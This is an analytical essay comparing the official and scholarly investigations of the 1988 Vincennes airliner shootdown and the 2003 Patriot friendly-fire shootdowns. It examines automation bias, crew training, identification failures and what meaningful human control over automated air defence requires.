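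Kahn and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They argue that Aegis worked correctly and that the crew, whom the Navy had taught to be sceptical of the system, failed to recognise what it was showing them. They are right about the altitude, since Aegis showed that the aircraft was climbing. They are wrong that Aegis also identified the aircraft as civilian, because it could not determine an aircraft's type. Even a crew that believed everything on its consoles would have had to work that out for itself.

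Kahn and colleagues describe the case as a bias against automation, which also implies distrust, but the testimony shows little sign of that. Rogers held fire at 20 miles because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft, which suggests that he took his instruments seriously. Part of their evidence for the Navy's scepticism is a training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown. The officers failed to look at accurate data, but nobody seems to have read it and disbelieved it because it came from a computer.

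The best evidence of misplaced trust in Aegis is Fogarty's conclusion that Admiral Less, who was in Bahrain, agreed to the engagement partly because he was confident in Rogers and partly because he was confident in what Aegis could do. The system's reputation apparently made the ship's report of an F-14 more convincing, although the system had not made the identification.

### Organisational failure

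Dotterway thought stress mattered less than Fogarty had concluded. She blamed a lack of negative feedback, which in engineering means a correction that pushes a system back when it drifts, such as the small rudder movements a pilot makes to stay on course. She drew the events as a network of influences and found that almost every link strengthened the crew's belief that the aircraft was attacking. The one exception was the officer who called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and he was not forceful enough to change anyone's mind.

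Besides the overloaded advisers and the missing data link to Bahrain, Dotterway gave other reasons the error went uncorrected. No American aircraft was close enough to look at the plane, and neither the air traffic controllers nor Sides intervened.

This list is useful for showing where the Navy could have added a check, but it is weaker as an explanation of the errors. Saying that feedback was missing comes close to saying that nobody corrected the mistake, and it does not explain why the coordinator reported a descent. Dotterway also undercounts the corrections, since Rogers's refusal to fire at 20 miles was surely one.

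The U.S. Department of Defense report contains more concrete evidence of organisational failure. On 8 June, less than a month before the shootdown, USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft. Dubai's controllers protested, and the American embassy apologised. Even so, the task force did not send its ships any airline schedules until 28 June, and its briefing for arriving ships did not cover particular air routes.

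The crews' experience would not have prepared them for an airliner either. Of the 150 challenges the task force issued in the month before the shootdown, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. So many people aboard Vincennes were using the internal circuit meant for the senior coordinators that it degraded, and the crew had to switch between two channels during the engagement.

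Ghasemi (2004), in *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, argues that the failure lay higher up, with commanders who put a very sophisticated ship into a limited fight among civilian traffic, a situation nobody had designed it for, because they expected it to make quick and accurate judgements there. Ghasemi's sources include a chapter on the shootdown in *Trapped in the Net*, Gene Rochlin's book about the unanticipated consequences of computerisation. Ghasemi is less reliable on the crew, and confuses Lustig, who had served on the ship for five years, with the inexperienced officer who had taken over Lustig's usual post.

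Fogarty's opinions give the broader argument some support. He wrote that the Navy had designed its tools for telling friendly from hostile aircraft mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate". Crowe defended the deployment, arguing that an Aegis cruiser was the best protection against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles, but he accepted that operating close to an airfield could severely erode the system's advantages. These conditions explain why the crew had so little time and such ambiguous evidence, but not why they got a plain number wrong.

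### The captain's conduct and USS Sides

Other critics have blamed Rogers personally. Ghasemi summarises a 1992 Newsweek investigation in which John Barry and Roger Charles called his actions reckless and accused the government of a cover-up. Crowe later admitted on ABC's Nightline that the ship had been inside Iranian waters, which the public version of the official report had left out.

The charge of recklessness, if it is fair, applies mainly to the gun battle. By closing with the boats, Rogers put himself in a position where he would have only minutes to judge an aircraft while directing a surface fight. Shortly before the ship opened fire, Less had asked it to verify that the boats were not leaving. Vincennes replied that they were approaching, so here too Less was relying on the ship's own report.

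Rogers told Fogarty that he had been prepared to break off until the boats turned towards his ships. In his interviews with Dotterway, he endorsed six considerations that Senator John Glenn had raised at a Senate hearing, all of them circumstances Rogers could not control, such as the surface battle and the unanswered warnings. All of this defends the decision to fire, given where the ship was, but does not answer the complaint that he should not have been there.

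Commander David Carlson, the captain of the frigate USS Sides, was following the same aircraft from about 18 miles away and judged it to be no threat. In a 1989 letter to the Naval Institute's *Proceedings*, which Dotterway quotes, he recalled that he "wondered aloud in disbelief" when Vincennes announced that it would fire. The two ships were in different situations:

| | USS Vincennes | USS Sides |
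|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's path | Straight towards the ship | Crossing, and due to pass at a distance |
| Gun battle | Firing at the boats | Not firing |
| Transponder replies | Mode III, and a Mode II reply that the crew matched to the wrong aircraft | Mode III |
| Altitude as the captain understood it | Falling, in the last seconds | About 11,000 feet |
| Captain's view of an F-14 | Could attack ships | Little known ability to attack ships |
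| Responsibility for firing | Captain Rogers | None |

Carlson judged that the aircraft posed no danger to Sides, but he did not conclude that it was an airliner. He relied on its distance and altitude as it passed, the lack of radar emissions, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. These were mostly reasons to think that even an F-14 would not endanger Sides, so his judgement contrasts less with the Vincennes crew's than it first appears.

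Two of Carlson's crew on Sides recognised the aircraft as a regular Iranian passenger flight. One said they had both told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another man recalled yelling in the control room about a commercial aircraft. On Sides, as on Vincennes, someone identified the aircraft correctly, but this did not change what the captain did. Carlson admitted that he had not thought to ask for a second look at the transponder reply, which might have given him grounds to try to dissuade Vincennes.

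The comparison with Carlson's ship shows that operators could interpret this aircraft correctly at the time, which counts against the view that the evidence was too poor to use. But it is a weak test of Rogers's judgement, because the aircraft was not flying towards Carlson's ship and Carlson did not have to decide whether to shoot.

### Trust in shipmates

Lustig's testimony bears most directly on whether this was automation bias. He told the investigators he had come to realise that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and knew to be reliable. He was speaking as a formal party to the investigation, after everyone knew that the aircraft had been an airliner, so he may partly have been justifying himself. But his account fits Crist's criticism that Lustig had passed on the altitude report without checking his console.

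Taken literally, Lustig's words mean that he trusted people over instruments, which is the reverse of automation bias. But anyone who hears a console operator call out an altitude will assume he is reading it from his screen, so Lustig's trust in his shipmates was partly trust in the data he thought they were relaying.

Whether such deference counts as deference to automation should depend on whether a machine or a person made the assessment. If Aegis had wrongly classified the airliner as a fighter and operators had passed this up to the captain, his acceptance would count as automation bias even if he never looked at a screen, because nobody who could have caught the machine's error would have checked it. On Vincennes, people made the identification and the computer only stored and displayed it, so accepting it was not deference to automation. The altitude report is an even weaker case,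 since the computer held the correct figure throughout. Admiral Less is a partial exception, because his faith in Aegis made him readier to accept the crew's mistake.

The shootdown therefore suggests that an assessment can gain authority as it moves up a chain of command without anyone rechecking it. A computer's mistake could gain authority in the same way, but the shootdown is poor evidence that people defer to machines.

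## What the investigations of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns found

In Iraq in 2003, Patriot displays twice within eleven days showed an incoming missile that did not exist, and each time the interceptors destroyed a friendly jet. These errors began in the Patriot system, unlike the error on the Vincennes, where people misidentified the airliner while the computer held accurate data.

Patriot's job in the campaign was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the public summary of a study by the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. The system had no air-defence role, although batteries could fire at anti-radiation missiles to protect themselves. A friendly jet was therefore in danger mainly if the system misidentified it as a missile.

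The public record on the Patriot shootdowns is thinner than the record on the Vincennes. The British Ministry of Defence published a six-page summary of the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the Tornado, and US Central Command, which ran the war, released only brief accounts of its findings. The Defense Science Board's full report remains secret. Much of the detail on the F/A-18 comes from Hawley, whose laboratory studied the human side of the shootdowns for the Army, and from Robert Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004), a Dallas television station's investigation that relies heavily on unnamed Army sources.

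### The Tornado, 22 March

At 23:48 Greenwich time on 22 March 2003 (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait), two Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun descending towards Ali Al Salem air base and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, instantly killing the pilot and navigator.

A Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The system picked up the Tornado and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. An anti-radiation missile would have been homing on their radar, so the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence. According to the Ministry of Defence, they had about one minute to decide.

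The RAF's board of inquiry worked in parallel with the American investigators. It had the jet's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses, and named eight contributory factors.

| Factor | The board's finding |
|---|---|
| Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles | They covered the many types available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and were therefore very broad |
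| Rules of engagement | They were too weak to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training did not focus on false alarms |
| Autonomous operation | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery |
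| Patriot's IFF procedures | The Mode 4 interrogator worked, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes |
| The Tornado's IFF | The transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Routes and airspace control | The procedures for returning aircraft did not allow for the positions and range of the Patriot batteries |
| Orders and instructions | The guidance for flying without IFF was misleading |

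Five of the eight factors concern Patriot and the way the Army used it. Central Command instead emphasized the failure of the jet's IFF transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported its conclusion that this failure had led the system to misidentify the jet, and that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and had not been negligent. The RAF board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but thought the rules inadequate. The board's account is more convincing, because a silent transponder does not by itself make a jet look like a missile, and the criteria for identifying a missile also had to be broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land.

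Some early explanations blamed the aircrew. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) relayed a report that the Tornado had missed the zone set aside for friendly aircraft re-entering Kuwait. According to other press accounts, which Riggs mentions, the crew had forgotten to switch on their IFF. The board found that the crew had followed the published speeds and heights for the return, and that the navigator had checked the IFF switches at the right times and had not turned the equipment off.

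The jet's transponder passed a ground test before the engines started, and an RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft logged no fault. But the board had no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any IFF interrogation during the mission, so it may not have transmitted at any point in the flight. After reviewing the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that a control authority test every aircraft's IFF after take-off.

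### What the Patriot crew could have checked

The crew made one check before firing, an IFF query, but the software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile. The board concluded that a correct Mode 4 reply would have prevented that classification. The missing reply then seemed to the crew to confirm the classification. An operator who believed the missile symbol would have expected no reply, since missiles do not carry transponders.

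Mode 1 might have provided another chance to identify the Tornado as friendly, and the board thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely. But the board also believed that the aircraft's IFF had probably lost power, and its summary does not explain how the Tornado could then have answered in Mode 1.

McCarthy's 2013 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, treated the accident as a failure of control across a whole system rather than a chain of broken parts. He concluded that the battery depended on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed. With a data link to its battalion, the battery could have received identifications from elsewhere, such as the American AWACS radar aircraft. McCarthy worked from the published findings and adds no new facts, but his analysis explains how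 one failed transponder could lead to a shootdown.

The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. In principle the crew could have asked for help by voice through the neighbouring battery. The summary does not record whether they tried, and a minute left little time to get an answer from headquarters.

The crew could also have delayed firing, and the board found that the system would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The system had based its classification partly on the shape of the descent. The summary does not include how long reclassification would have taken or how much of the minute the crew used. If it would have taken more than a minute, the crew would have had to wait until it was too late to stop a real missile.

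The Tornado case clearly meets two of the four conditions set out earlier: the machine's assessment was wrong, and the crew could have refused. The engagement mode is somewhat uncertain. According to the board's summary, the crew launched the missile, but Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. Even in automatic mode, the crew would have had a veto and some time to use it.

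It is much less clear whether the operators could have obtained information that exposed the error. They had to go through a radio relay to get the battalion's air picture, the Mode 1 codes were missing, and the flight path had not yet changed. The jet's speed might have helped, since Patriot operators can call up a track's speed, but the summary does not mention what the console showed about it.

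The crew did make one check on the classification, but that check could hardly have contradicted it. This looks more like nominal control than automation bias. They had no known evidence against the missile symbol. To save the Tornado, they would have had to distrust the system enough in general to hold fire while a missile seemed to be coming at them.

### Earlier false alarms

An incident some 12 hours before the Tornado was lost had already given grounds for such doubt. According to a log of the air battle quoted in *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004), an article on the military blog DefenseTech, a battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and fired a missile before the crew could override the system. US Space Command then confirmed that the track was false.

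This may have been a third wrong engagement that happened to hit nobody, but it is hard to reconcile with the official numbers. Hawley counted eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the war, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against the jets (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Either the count leaves out shots at nothing, or the log is wrong. If the log is right, this engagement is also the clearest example of a crew in automatic mode having a veto but no time to use it.

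Riggs saw other false alarms himself in the weeks before the invasion, when he was in Kuwait with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, which later shot down the F/A-18. Soldiers in its operations centre were watching the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had come close to shooting down a Navy F-18. Officers said they had never seen anything like these false tracks before they came to Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports on the problem, which he said went to higher command.

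A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks too. Riggs quotes an internal report that the Army had put online by mistake. In it, the Army conceded that nobody passed this experience on to Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper from that September, also notes that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell each other about the anomalies they had seen.

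It is not known whether the crew that shot down the Tornado had heard of any of this. An operator deciding whether to believe a missile symbol needs to know how often such symbols have been wrong. The Army had that information in several places but did not give it to everyone who needed it.

### The F-16 and the "second look"

Two days after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot who believed that a Patriot radar had targeted his plane fired a missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. In an unconfirmed account, StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console, which would explain the lack of injuries.

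The pilot's mistake resembled the one on Vincennes more than those of the Patriot crews. According to StrategyPage, he was looking for Iraqi air defences and a ground radar really was tracking his aircraft, but he was wrong about whose radar it was.

Commanders had meanwhile tried to make another accident like the Tornado shootdown less likely. According to Hawley, they had Patriot units keep the system in automatic engagement mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target and prepare to engage it, but nothing would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The commanders apparently wanted a "second look" at each target before firing.

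This kept the speed of automatic mode while adding a human decision, but at an awkward point. When the system was on automatic and a target was already on the screen, making a launcher ready was the decision to fire, even though "ready" ordinarily suggests that the decision is still to come. Anyone who wanted to check the target again had to do so before giving that order.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

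Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In his last e-mail home, he had named the Patriot batteries as one of his main concerns, according to UPI (2003). Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division near Karbala, in central Iraq, as it advanced on Baghdad. Officers expected Iraq to attack there with missiles carrying chemical weapons.

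Central Command released a summary of its investigation twenty months later. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery mistook White's jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command centre, where operators also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the fighting, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the troops around it. Riggs's sources identified the second battery as Echo Battery. Their version and Hawley's differ from Central Command's on several points.

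| | Central Command | Hawley in 2017 | Riggs's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the displays showed | White's jet, which operators mistook for a missile | A false ballistic-missile track | White's jet under a ballistic-missile symbol, with a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at Echo |
| Cause of the error | Not explained | Electromagnetic interference affecting the radar | Not established |
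| The order | The command centre put the targeted battery on "launch status" | The tactical director told the batteries to bring their launchers "to ready" | An officer at the command centre told Echo to bring up its launchers |
| The launch | Two missiles, after a breach of procedure | The automatic mode fired from the first available launcher | An automated sequence fired two missiles |

The three accounts agree more closely on the launch than press reports at the time suggested. The Washington Post wrote that the command centre had ordered two missiles launched. According to the passage NBC News quotes from the summary, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status", two interceptors were launched, and someone violated the "proper procedures for obtaining launch status" in the process. This is a narrower claim, close to Hawley's description of an order to make launchers ready followed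 by an automatic shot. Central Command did not specify the violation. It may have been omitting the second look, but that is a guess.

The accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, wanted only to get ready, and that he either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles or forgot it under pressure. Central Command's summary describes a staff who "had to quickly launch a countermissile". The director had an obvious reason to say afterwards that he had not intended a launch, but only Hawley's version explains why a safeguard that everyone knew about failed to produce a pause.

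### Two batteries, one error

Central Command found that the reports from the two batteries and the command centre reinforced each other, making operators "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". According to Riggs's sources, the symbol on Echo's display indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile, and it looked unlike any false track its soldiers had seen before. They therefore had some reason to believe this track was real, even though they knew about the false ones.

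Agreement between observers is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason. These batteries belonged to the same weapon system and were watching the same crowded sky. The Army command responsible for Patriot in the theatre described "cluttered cyberspace", in which signals from the many electronic systems on the battlefield interfered with each other. The command thought this could have contributed to the loss of the American fighter, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*. If interference or shared software misled one radar, it could mislead another, and a matching report from the second would increase confidence more than it should.

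On Vincennes, the crew had also come to trust the F-14 label more as it passed from one person to the next. But Echo and the other battery had separate radars, so their agreement looked like an independent check.

### How the interceptor found the jet

Hawley's accounts of what the radar was tracking do not quite match. In 2011 he wrote that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he described a false track, with no ballistic missile behind it. The interceptor, a PAC-3, uses its own seeker as it nears the target. By Hawley's 2017 account, it searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and homed on White's jet, which happened to be there.

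If the system misclassified the jet itself, the hit is easy to explain, because the interceptor flew towards the object that the radar was following. The Defense Science Board also says that the system classified the aircraft. If the track was false, White's jet must have been close to the spot where the computer expected to intercept a missile that was not there.

That coincidence is possible in a busy sky, but it is less likely because Riggs's sources said the symbol for White's wingman also changed from unknown to ballistic missile soon after the launch. A system that displayed both jets as missiles was probably responding to the jets. Interference may have corrupted the tracks of real aircraft, in which case both of Hawley's descriptions are partly right.

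Data from the battalion's electronic recorders might have settled this, but according to Riggs, none were working. He had often heard soldiers complain that the recorders broke down and that spares were scarce. The Defense Science Board wrote more generally that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the incidents.

White's transponder probably could not have protected him either. Patriot did not look for an IFF signal from a target it had identified as a missile, according to a May 2003 news report reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004). The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado sent an IFF query, so this cannot have been true of every kind of missile track, but it may have been true of ballistic missiles.

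### Who could have stopped the launch

Echo's crew could test the identification by pressing a tab for "track amplification data", which showed whether a target was flying as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. Riggs's sources said that the interceptors launched before anyone could check. The crew then saw on their screens that the target had been destroyed, and celebrated.

An Army board of inquiry later decided that the tactical director had had enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley thought this unfair and called it an obvious case of hindsight bias. The timing supports him. White radioed that he had seen two launches, and his father said Navy officials had told him that the missiles destroyed the jet in less than ten seconds. In that time the director would have had to realise that his order had fired the missiles, doubt a target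 that two batteries had confirmed, and abort the missiles. Central Command eventually concluded that no disciplinary action was warranted.

Another crew, Alpha Battery, refused an order to launch at a track that was in fact White's wingman. Alpha was about 100 miles south of Echo, farther from the supposed threat, and had more time, so its officers held fire to examine the flight data. The next day, after Echo lost contact with the command centre, its display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Echo's officers had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The tracks were believed to be friendly aircraft.

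Both stories come from Riggs's unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence than the official findings. If they are accurate, people twice overruled a machine that was wrong, once against orders. Alpha's refusal is the better example of an effective human check, because its officers had time to look at data that could distinguish a jet from a missile. Echo's officers seem to have relied on general distrust of the system, which would have led them to dismiss a real missile if there had been one among the fifteen.

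### The F/A-18 and the four conditions

The system's assessment was wrong in every account of the F/A-18 case. The tactical director also had the authority to refuse, because he could have left the launchers on standby. There was speed data that would have exposed the error, but Echo's crew probably could not read it in time. The time for a second look would have been before the director gave his order, but it is unclear whether he could have asked for the data then.

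Whether anyone accepted the assessment without weighing it depends on which account is right. If the command centre meant to fire, its staff approved a machine's mistake after hearing what they thought was independent confirmation. They weighed the evidence but put too much trust in reports that could share a fault. If Hawley is right, nobody approved the shot. The director believed the missile track enough to want his launchers ready, but White died because the director misunderstood the state of his own weapon and therefore what his order would do. Automation bias is a poor description of that mistake.

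CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, lists the F/A-18 shootdown among its examples of fallible human judgement. It argues that human control over the final decision to fire does not reliably prevent mistaken attacks, and that control should extend across the whole targeting process. On Hawley's account, no person fired the missile, so the shootdown is an odd example of bad judgement in the final decision. But it supports CNA's wider recommendation well, because the decisions that mattered came earlier, when people left the system in automatic mode and relied on launcher status as the safeguard.

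After White's death, commanders barred fully automatic launcher modes, according to The National Interest's *Fact*. Hawley reports that the Air Force also took away Patriot units' authority to fire even in self-defence.

### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board studied Patriot's performance. It judged the missile defence a substantial success but named three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents.

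The board first criticized IFF. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the members were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. With so many friendly flights passing so many batteries, even a very rare failure was likely to cause an accident eventually. The board also called for safe return corridors for aircraft, consistent with the RAF's criticism of the Tornado's route. IFF clearly mattered to the Tornado's loss, but there is no comparable evidence that a transponder fault contributed to White's.

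Patriot units also lacked shared situational awareness, meaning a common picture of what was in the air. The board found that Patriot, AWACS aircraft and Aegis ships lacked the communication links and the means of matching tracks, although American planners tended to assume that they routinely did both. A battery could therefore be "very much alone", as the one that shot down the Tornado was. Linking units is not a complete remedy, however. In the F/A-18 shootdown, the Patriot units were in contact and passed the error to one another, which made the false missile more convincing. A link to a different kind of sensor might have exposed it.

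The third shortfall was in the system's operating protocol. It was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. This design suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace with many friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to make it possible.

The board examined the shootdowns and asked for more human control. Commentators who cite the same events as evidence against human approval draw nearly the opposite conclusion. The board's advice fits the F/A-18 shootdown best, because a separate firing step after the launchers were ready would have given the tactical director the pause he apparently thought he had. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already had to decide whether to fire. They needed another way to identify the target, and perhaps more than a minute to use it.

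## Studies of how Patriot and Aegis crews were trained to use automation

Giving Patriot's operators more control would help only if they could tell when the system was wrong. While the Defense Science Board was still at work, the Army asked its own researchers why crews had trusted the system so readily.

### The Army Research Laboratory's study

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked for the study in early 2004. He wanted to know how to make crews vigilant at the right time when their work consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He suspected that crews lacked vigilance and had an "absolute trust in automation".

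*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for matching equipment to its users, describes how the team Hawley led spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watching Patriot crews train and operate. Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where the two shootdowns were almost inevitable, rather than have them reconstructed again.

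The team's answer was a chain of causes that began long before the war:

1. Patriot's designers automated many functions and left the operators to handle whatever the system could not. They paid little attention to whether people could do these leftover jobs.
2. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem, and it did not feature in the operators' training or procedures.
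3. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, its units came to value "trusting the system without question".
4. Crews trained by repeating fixed routines, which the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in key control posts.
5. The crews therefore relied on the system more than its accuracy justified.

The Army had assumed that operators would make up for the classification errors it knew about, but Hawley found that it had never tested that assumption. For about twenty years, specialists assessed how well Patriot suited its users, mostly by examining controls and displays and handing out questionnaires. When tests exposed human errors, officials commonly dismissed them as isolated training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed. The specialists' reports on Patriot never mentioned the Vincennes, although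 researchers in their field had discussed it widely.

Hawley writes that after 1991 the Army also reduced its crews' experience and training. In Armed Forces Journal he added that operators need several years of full-time work to become competent, but the Army's personnel system kept moving people to other jobs. The Army's board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

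The vigilance Vane asked about is hard to sustain. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research in which even highly motivated people could watch a quiet display effectively for only about half an hour. Lapses of attention mainly explain why operators miss signals, but the Patriot crews of 2003 had noticed the missile symbols. They had more trouble with Vane's "one minute of panic", when they had to work out what was happening and decide whether to believe the system.

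The study is strong evidence about how the Army trained its crews, because the RAF inquiry, the Army's board and the Defense Science Board all criticised the same habits. It is weaker evidence that this training caused the two shootdowns. Vane had suggested the diagnosis when he asked for the study, and Hawley had expected such accidents for years. The report does not make clear whether the team interviewed anyone from the crews that fired, and it does not compare those crews with crews that held fire.

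### The warning of 1992

In 1992 Hawley was working on automated command and control for the air defence community at Fort Bliss. He concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode, and warned the people who developed the system and its training, without effect. He also wrote a paper on the subject, which was not published until 2005. After the war, a warrant officer who had been one of the Army inquiry's lead technical specialists told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

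The version published in 2005 cannot confirm this, because Hawley and his co-authors had updated it with later research and references to the 2003 war. A better check is *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), a report for another Army research institute on work done in 1992 and 1993. It warned that operators who merely monitor a computer lose track of the situation and gradually lose their skills. When something abnormal happens, they may notice it late and take too long to act.

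The Army therefore had a printed warning about the general problem nine years before the war. The report's statement of the problem does not mention excessive trust or friendly aircraft, so the evidence for the more specific prediction comes from Hawley's account and the warrant officer's remark. Hawley says specialists can predict the kinds of error people will make with automation, but not how many or when.

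### Where automatic mode came from

An engineer at Patriot's prime contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, the first operational American defence against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once someone had given Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers this reasonable for a system meant to fight "the first salvo of the Battle of Armageddon at the edge of space".

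In a nuclear attack, a warhead that got through could destroy a city, so it made sense to accept a high risk of firing at the wrong object. Few if any friendly aircraft would have been flying at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, among friendly aircraft, where tracks are often ambiguous and a wrong shot can kill the people it is meant to protect. Hawley calls Patriot's engagement logic "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or unclear situations unreliably.

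According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. A system that mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley says the system had the mode because Safeguard's logic was available and a mostly automatic defence might be useful in some Cold War situations. The Army changed its practice when it began using Patriot against ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, it came away from the war very confident in the system. By 2002 the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn and colleagues.

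The Safeguard story depends on what one unnamed engineer told Hawley. If true, it explains why operators had so few chances to intervene in automatic mode, but not why Patriot misclassified the jets as missiles. The Tornado matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the RAF inquiry criticised those criteria as too broad. Kahn and colleagues write that in some incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. If that was true of the Tornado, the logic inherited from Safeguard may have had little to do with its loss.

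### What "positive human control" requires

Hawley claims that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." That description fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fairly well, since their approval added little to what the system showed them.

The claim is too strong as a general rule. If Riggs's sources are right, Alpha and Echo batteries both held fire on false missile tracks, although their crews had presumably trained in much the same way. Alpha had time to examine the flight data, and Echo had just seen the system fail. Enough time or recent experience of a failure can evidently make up for some poor training.

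Sources disagree about how much time the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire on the Tornado. Hawley's 2007 report gives less than ten seconds, while the RAF inquiry estimated about a minute. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the jet's classification and its destruction. The RAF figure is probably the most reliable because the inquiry examined this accident in detail, whereas Hawley mentions his figure in passing. A well-trained operator might be able to check a target's speed and height in a minute but could do very little in ten seconds.

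Hawley's other work suggests what the missing definition of "positive human control" might include. In 2007 he wrote that soldiers must be the ultimate decision-makers and that uncritically accepting the system's recommendation does not count as deciding. In 2011 he added that crews need equipment that lets them understand the situation and the expertise to interpret what they see.

This is much more demanding than having someone at the console, but it still doesn't set a standard that a crew could pass or fail. An exercise could set one if trainers mixed false classifications with real ones and counted how many false ones the crew rejected and how many genuine missiles it rejected by mistake.

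By 2017 Hawley doubted that training could solve the problem. He was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for people supervising a nearly autonomous system, and wrote that expecting them to supervise it reliably was in many respects unreasonable. This is hard to reconcile with his view that better training is essential, unless training improves human approval as a check without ever making it dependable.

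In their 2005 paper, Hawley and colleagues call it "totally unacceptable" to let a computer launch nuclear missiles without human consent, and give this as an example of a task that designers must leave to people whatever the machine can do. But the rest of the paper mostly describes how people who supervise automation lose the awareness and skill they need to intervene, so a rule requiring consent would also have to ensure that the person could refuse.

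### Army and Navy practice

Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system to show that two organisations can use similar technology very differently. They argue that the Army leaned towards trusting the system and the Navy towards trusting its operators. The table follows their account, except for the size of the Patriot crew, which comes from Hawley.

| | Army crews with Patriot | Navy crews with Aegis |
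|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Automatic engagement as the default in 2002 | Decisions by people, though the system can fire by itself |
| Who handles a track | Two people in a van | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment can fail, and an emphasis on personal responsibility |
| Accidents discussed | Two jets shot down in 2003 | One airliner shot down in 1988 |

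The evidence is better for the Army than for the Navy. Several inquiries criticised Patriot training, and the Army's own guidance set the default mode. For their account of the Navy, Kahn and colleagues rely heavily on the 1991 training manual, which was written after the Vincennes shootdown, and on their doubtful reading of that accident as a case of bias against automation. Hawley instead argues that the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns showed similar problems with human control and expertise.

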